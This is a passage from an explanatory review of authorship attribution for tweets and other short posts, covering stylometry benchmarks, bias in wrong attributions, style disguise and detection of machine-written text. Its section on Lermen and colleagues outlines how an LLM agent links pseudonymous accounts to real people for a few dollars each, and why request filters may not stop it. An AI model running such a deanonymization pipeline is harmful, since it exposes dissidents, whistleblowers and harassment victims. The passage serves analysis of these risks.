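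and the mean is taken over all queries. In the smaller test $R$ is 300. Suppose one of the author's tweets comes first and the other 299 are spread evenly through the remaining 14,999 places. The query counts as a complete success for rank-1 accuracy, yet its average precision is only about 2%. A score of 14.3% is well above that, but it still means that most of an author's tweets were far down the list. The program could often find one tweet that resembled the query. It could not gather everything that the writer had posted.

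Bertocco and colleagues, whose program had to work from a single tweet, contrast their task with a well-known attribution from 2022, when two teams of researchers looked for the author of the messages behind QAnon, a far-right conspiracy theory. The teams had 13 suspects, about 100,000 words of the anonymous messages and at least 12,000 words by each suspect. At 14.2 words per tweet, the average in the corpus of Schwartz and colleagues, that is about 7,000 anonymous tweets and 850 known ones per suspect. Evidence from outside the texts also supported the result, including the times of messages in which suspects said they had discovered QAnon. Bertocco and colleagues consider the attribution a success, but they also see the amount of help the teams had as a sign of how hard the task is.

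### When and where people post

In 2017, Rocha and co-authors had called for algorithms that use context as well as wording. Andrews and Bishop (2019) built one in *Learning Invariant Representations of Social Media Users*. Their neural network takes as input an "episode", usually 16 posts by one account, including each post's text, the hour of the day and the place where it appeared. On the discussion site Reddit, the place is the subreddit, a forum on a particular subject. The network turns the episode into a vector of 512 numbers, and training brings the vectors of episodes from the same account closer together.

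In the Reddit test, the network had to match an episode from the first half of September 2016 to one by the same user from the second half, among 111,396 accounts. It ranked the right account first 15% of the time using the text alone, and did equally well using the subreddits alone. Combining text and subreddits raised this to 41%, and adding the hour raised it to 44%. The network performed nearly as well on users absent from the training data.

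On Twitter, context added almost nothing to the network's accuracy. Among 169,663 accounts, it ranked the right one first 7.7% of the time from text alone, 7.8% with the hour added, and 7.3% with a marker for retweets as well. A person's choice of subreddits reveals a lot about their interests, but a retweet marker is less informative because nearly everybody on Twitter retweets. The Twitter data was also more limited, because Andrews and Bishop had as little as 1% of all posts and compared episodes from August and October.

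Even the Reddit result may not carry over to investigations, since the test matched each account with itself. Someone who opens a second account to harass a colleague probably won't use it in the same forums as the first. Andrews and Bishop came closer to that situation by testing the network on Wikipedia editors accused of using extra accounts to support their own contributions. Using text alone, the network determined whether two accounts belonged to the same person with 72% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The test had only 54 cases, and the correct answers were taken from the Wikipedia community's verdicts, which may sometimes have been wrong.

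### Who gets the blame when the author is missing

Bertocco and colleagues call their test open-set because the test authors are absent from the training data. Yet every query had tweets by its true author in the gallery, and the same is true of the episodes Andrews and Bishop used on Reddit and Twitter. A system that can recognize new authors saves investigators from retraining it for each case, but it does not help when the culprit is not among the suspects, because it still ranks one of them first.

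In *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media*, Wyss and Overdorf (2026) studied whether authorship classifiers make more mistakes for some groups of people than for others. They collected comments by Reddit users who had publicly stated their gender, native language or year of birth, and trained a classifier on about 5,000 words from each of 4, 8 or 16 suspects. As long as the true author was among the suspects, they found no sign of bias. With 16 suspects, the classifier was right about 70% of the time regardless of the mix of people, and it made mistakes about equally often for each group.

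They then removed the true author from the suspects, so that every answer was wrong. The classifier tended to choose someone from the same group as the author. For both women's and men's comments, it chose someone of the author's gender more often than someone of the other gender. With 8 or 16 suspects, it also tended to choose someone of the author's generation. The pattern for native language was less consistent. When the non-native speakers of English all shared a first language, the classifier was especially likely to confuse them with one another.

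Wyss and Overdorf offer an explanation for why the ordinary test missed this. When the true author is available, most mistakes involve comments in which people depart from their usual style, so they reveal little about what the writer has in common with others. Without the true author, the classifier also has to assign typical comments to someone else, and it picks the person whose usual style is most similar.

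The comments were at least 128 words long, about nine times the length of an average tweet, so the effect may be weaker on Twitter. The statistical tests also establish that the tendency exists but don't measure how large it is. Still, the tendency could make a wrong answer unusually convincing. If the police already believe that the writer is a young woman whose first language is Portuguese, and the program names a suspect who fits that description, the match will look like confirmation, even though it may only reflect that people with similar backgrounds write alike.

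The remedy is to let the program return "none of these", as the classify-verify method of Stolerman and colleagues does. This requires a much stricter threshold than comparing two accounts does. With a false-match rate of 15% and independent comparisons, the chance that at least one of 50 innocent suspects will pass is $1-0.85^{50}$, or more than 99.9%. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a false-match rate of about 0.1% per suspect. A threshold that strict would also reject many true authors, especially when the police have only a few tweets to compare.

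## Language models as investigators and as authors, 2023 to 2026

People often mention facts about themselves online, such as a job, a city or a former university. A detective can use these facts to identify the owner of an anonymous account, but it may take hours. Large language models (LLMs) can look up such facts, unlike programs that count n-grams. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) measured how well LLMs perform deanonymization, which means linking an anonymous or pseudonymous account to a person or to another account.

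### Identifying people by what they reveal

The researchers began with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. These users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the researchers knew who they were. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, user names and personal web addresses, but kept institutions, interests and other details that many people share. An agent, a language model that could search the web and choose its own next steps, then tried to identify each person.

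It identified the right person 226 times and the wrong one 25 times, and gave no answer in the remaining cases, for a recall of 67% at a precision of 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

The agent also had some success with genuinely anonymous material, a set of interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. It seems to have correctly identified nine of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, and misidentified two. The researchers had no answer key and checked the matches by hand, so they are unsure of the exact number.

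In a larger test, researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. A model turned each account into a short biography, and a search program picked out the 100 biographies most similar to each LinkedIn profile. A second model chose the most likely match, or none, and a stronger model checked the choice and gave it a confidence score. The researchers could make the answers more reliable by accepting only those with high scores, but this left them with fewer answers.

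The full system found 45.1% of the matches at 99% precision, compared with 4.4% for the similarity search alone and 0.1% for an older method. The older method came from a well-known attack on anonymous Netflix ratings and compared accounts on 332 attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages. It did not analyze writing style, so the rise from 0.1% to 45.1% does not measure how much better language models are than stylometry.

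In a harder task, the system had to match what 9,781 Reddit users wrote in a large film forum to what they wrote in five smaller ones, based on their opinions of films alone. Recall at 99% precision was only 2.8%. People who had written more were easier to find. At 90% precision, the system found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

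Lermen and colleagues warn that the Hacker News profiles in their study are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, because people who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide. They expect the system to find fewer ordinary users, but argue that its answers would still be reliable because it would not make wrong guesses any more often. That conclusion doesn't follow, because finding fewer people lowers precision even if the number of wrong guesses stays the same. If the agent still made 25 mistakes in 338 attempts but found only 34 people instead of 226, its precision would fall from 90% to 58%.

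Precision also depends on how many of the accounts have a match to find. If that share is $\pi$, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+\pi W+(1-\pi)F}$$

Here $R$ is the share of matchable accounts that the system matches correctly, $W$ is the share of matchable accounts that it matches wrongly, and $F$, the open-set error, is the share of unmatchable accounts for which it names somebody. $F$ matters most when few accounts are matchable.

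Lermen and colleagues calculate from a test on Reddit comments that a version of their system would still find about 9% of matches at 90% precision if only one account in 10,000 had a match. With $\pi=0.0001$ and $R=0.09$, $F$ can then be no more than about one in a million. But the test had only about 5,000 unmatchable accounts, so the system could reach that rate only by making no wrong guesses about them. A perfect score on 5,000 accounts is compatible with a true $F$ of 0.06%, which would reduce precision to about 1.5%. The result is encouraging for an attacker, but the test was far too small to establish it.

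All these systems rely mainly on what people say about themselves and their interests. Stylometry researchers try to keep topic from influencing the result, whereas Lermen and colleagues use it as their main evidence. Their work therefore does more to answer the 2017 call for algorithms that use context than to improve the analysis of style. It would help little with a new account that has posted only threats.

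### Harassers and whistleblowers

The same authorship methods can identify a harasser or a whistleblower. Patrick Juola, a computer scientist who has used stylometry in court cases and for newspapers, discusses both kinds of use in *Authorship Studies and the Dark Side of Social Media Analytics* (Juola, 2020). In 2013, his analysis helped a British newspaper establish that J. K. Rowling had written a crime novel under a pseudonym. In another case, an activist sought asylum on the basis of having anonymously criticized a foreign government online. Authorship analysis could support that claim, but the government could have used the same analysis to identify the activist.

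People who want privacy online often keep a pseudonymous account separate from their professional one. Juola warned that this gives limited protection if a computer can link the two by writing style. Each link also adds text to analyse, which makes the next link easier. Juola thought users could do little about this short of leaving social media or having a person or a program rewrite everything they post.

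For short posts, this warning went beyond the evidence of the time, since Andrews and Bishop's network had rarely picked out the right Twitter account from text alone. Lermen and colleagues make the warning more urgent, mainly because their system costs only a few dollars per account. They point out that it uses the same clues a skilled investigator would notice. Most pseudonymous users used to be protected because nobody would spend hours identifying them, and a few dollars is a much weaker deterrent. A government could use such a system to search for dissidents, or a stalker to search for a victim.

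Society can restrict who uses such methods, as it does with wiretaps, and courts can require the police to justify a search and can examine the evidence afterwards. These controls do not restrain a private person with access to a commercial language model. AI companies could try to block requests to identify an author, but Lermen and colleagues doubt this would work because each step looks like ordinary summarising or searching. They withheld their code and data to avoid making such attacks easier, whereas Rocha's group had shared both.

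False matches are also dangerous, because a government that trusts one will punish someone who did not write the message. That person may well resemble the real author demographically, given the pattern in wrong attributions.

### Disguising one's style

Brennan and colleagues reported in 2012 that writers could protect themselves very effectively from identification by changing how they write. Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* and found that disguise helps, but probably less than the original study suggested.

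The original study lacked a control group. It compared the program's accuracy on disguised essays with its accuracy on the participants' existing work, where each person tended to write about similar subjects. Topic therefore helped the program identify who wrote the existing work but not who wrote the disguised essays, which made the disguise look more effective than it was.

For the new experiment, participants supplied about 6,500 words of earlier writing and then wrote an essay of about 500 words describing their neighbourhood. Wang and colleagues randomly assigned them to write it normally, hide their style in any way they liked, or imitate the novelist Cormac McCarthy. They also used Google Translate to translate the normal essays into another language and back. The table shows how often a support vector machine then identified the author.

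| Essay | 10 candidates | 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Written normally | 36.6% | 30.2% |
| Translated into German and back | 26.5% | 22.6% |
| Translated into Japanese and back | 23.6% | 19.6% |
| Imitating McCarthy | 21.5% | too few writers |
| Style hidden freely | 14.0% | 4.3% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 5% |

When people disguised their style freely, accuracy fell close to the level of guessing. But the groups were small, with 27 people hiding their style, 17 imitating McCarthy and 21 writing normally. Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 random candidate sets from each group and compared the results statistically, but the same few people recur across those sets. The very small p-values they report therefore don't show that other writers would do as well.

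An essay of this length has about as many words as 40 tweets. Someone disguising a single tweet has fewer chances to make a mistake, but the owner of a busy account would have to keep up the disguise for months.

Automatic translation takes no skill, but it sometimes leaves misspellings unchanged. One participant's "optomistic" was still misspelled after translation into German and back, and character n-grams can capture this kind of habit. Online translators also expose the draft to anyone monitoring the connection, so Wang and colleagues advise people at serious risk to use only offline tools.

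A language model could rewrite the text more thoroughly, as Juola had imagined a program doing in 2020, but Wang and colleagues leave that for further study. Their translation results suggest that some of a person's style can survive an automatic rewrite, since accuracy after translation was still more than twice the chance level. Even a perfect disguise of style would leave identifying facts in the text. If a whistleblower describes a meeting that six people attended, the list of possible writers narrows to those six.

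### Whether a machine wrote it

The tweets in the 2017 comparison were from 2014, when researchers could assume that people had written most of them. An investigator today may also need to find out whether a language model wrote a threatening post and, if so, which model it was and who was using it.

Detecting machine-generated text, meaning text written wholly or partly by a language model, is a yes-or-no problem, like authorship verification. But verification compares a text with samples by one author, whereas machine-generated text can come from many models, each of which can write in many styles. PAN, a long-running series of competitions in authorship analysis, linked the two problems in 2024 with a task called "Generative AI Authorship Verification", in which programs had to pick the human text out of a pair.

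Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people. The participants could not reliably tell human writing from the output of six language models, even small ones that anyone can download. Those who said they had relevant expertise did somewhat better, and accuracy fell after about 30 texts as readers tired.

Many programs detect machine-written text by looking for unusual predictability, because language models tend to choose likely words. They calculate how many bits a language model would need to encode the text, and a low number suggests that a machine wrote it. This calculation resembles the compression method in the 2017 comparison.

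Tweets are a problem here as well, because each word supplies only a little evidence. If the words supplied equal and independent amounts, the equal error rate for a text of $n$ words would be

$$\text{EER}=\Phi(-a\sqrt{n})$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $a$ measures how informative a typical word is. Take a detector with an equal error rate of 1% on 500-word articles. On a 14-word tweet, its rate would be about 35%, not far from the 50% of a coin toss. Pooling 20 tweets from the same account would bring it down to about 4%. Real words are not independent, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but they show why a detector that works on news articles may be almost useless for one tweet. Pooling also works only if the same kind of author, human or machine, wrote all 20.

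Researchers at the University of São Paulo have developed a detector for fake news written by AI. Bernardes (2026) reported in the university's newspaper in October that the detector distinguished texts very well in laboratory tests and could help classify material in Portuguese (*Sistema identifica no computador fake news produzidas por inteligência artificial*).

A classifier that does well in the laboratory can do poorly on other kinds of text. In *Fake News Detection in Portuguese Under Large Language Model-Generated Content*, Silva and Amamou studied the related task of telling false news from true when language models write some of it. Standard classifiers did best when the training and test texts were of the same kind, but the researchers' own framework did better when they differed. Investigators will usually face texts that differ from the training data, since new models keep appearing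 and offenders choose their own prompts.

A detector can also learn misleading patterns from its training data. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) examines how the conditions in which people and machines produce Russian texts can distort detection. A check of the human-written documents found six news articles from one collection in which between a tenth and a third of the text was repeated, apparently because of faults in the files. A program trained on such articles might treat repeated blocks as a sign of a human author, the same kind of mistake as confusing an author's topic with their style.

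### Which model wrote it

Identifying which language model generated a text is authorship attribution with models as the candidates. AuTexTification, a 2023 competition, included both detection and attribution of machine-generated text. Attribution to a model is easier in one respect than attribution to a person, because the police may have only a few known tweets from a suspect. With a public model, they can generate as many samples as they like on the same subject as the anonymous post.

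In *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text Using Style Representations* (2024), Rivera-Soto, Andrews, Bishop and colleagues found that the representations neural networks had learned for the styles of human writers also separated people from language models. With a handful of examples from each of several models, the method could also predict which one had written a text.

The weak point is the set of candidate models, which may not include the true source, just as a list of human suspects may not. Companies release new models and update old ones, and anyone can privately retrain a downloadable model. A user can also ask a model for a different style, so the samples investigators collect may not resemble the post in question.

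A correct answer may still be useful because, if the post came from a commercial service, the company may have records of who requested it. The wording itself does little to help identify that person when millions of people use the same model.

### Which person was behind it

Attribution can go wrong when two people use the same language model. Suppose the real author of a threat, who normally writes without help, has a model write it, and an innocent suspect routinely uses the same model to polish posts. The threat may then resemble the innocent suspect's known tweets more than the real author's. Verification can also fail, because two accounts whose owners use the same model may look like one person's work.

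A model can also imitate a particular person's writing. The user who wrote "yew" for "you" was easy to recognise in 2013, but anyone can now paste a few of that user's tweets into a chatbot and ask for another in the same style. The features that make an author easy to identify, such as an odd spelling or a regular sign-off, are also the easiest to copy. Stylometry could help expose a clumsy imitation by comparing a suspicious message with the account owner's usual writing. Butzke and Brocardo (2025) studied this use in *Identifying fakes in social media text messages using Stylometry*, and Brocardo had earlier written a thesis on using style to continuously check who is typing. But if a good imitation passes the check, the result will count as evidence that the victim wrote it.

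Authorship is less clear when a person and a model both contribute to a message. A person may write the message and have a model correct the spelling, or the model may write it and the person may add a name and an insult. *Real, Fake, or Manipulated?* (2025) treats machine-influenced text as a separate problem because "human or machine" does not describe it well. Attribution depends largely on which part the person wrote. Correcting a habitual misspelling removes one clue but may leave the choice of words unchanged. In a 14-word tweet, a few such corrections could remove most of the evidence.

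Language models also make a suspect's known tweets less reliable as training data. If the suspect began using a language model after writing those tweets, a program trained on them will rely on habits that no longer appear. If the training tweets include machine-written ones, the program will learn a mixture of the suspect's style and the model's.

Investigators may learn more from a whole campaign than from one message. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) addresses how to recover the process that produced an AI-driven influence campaign. To identify the person who ran it, investigators also need account records, posting times, or details in the messages that few people could have known. A language model can replace all of a harasser's phrasing, but a threat that mentions where the victim parked that morning still narrows down who could have sent it.
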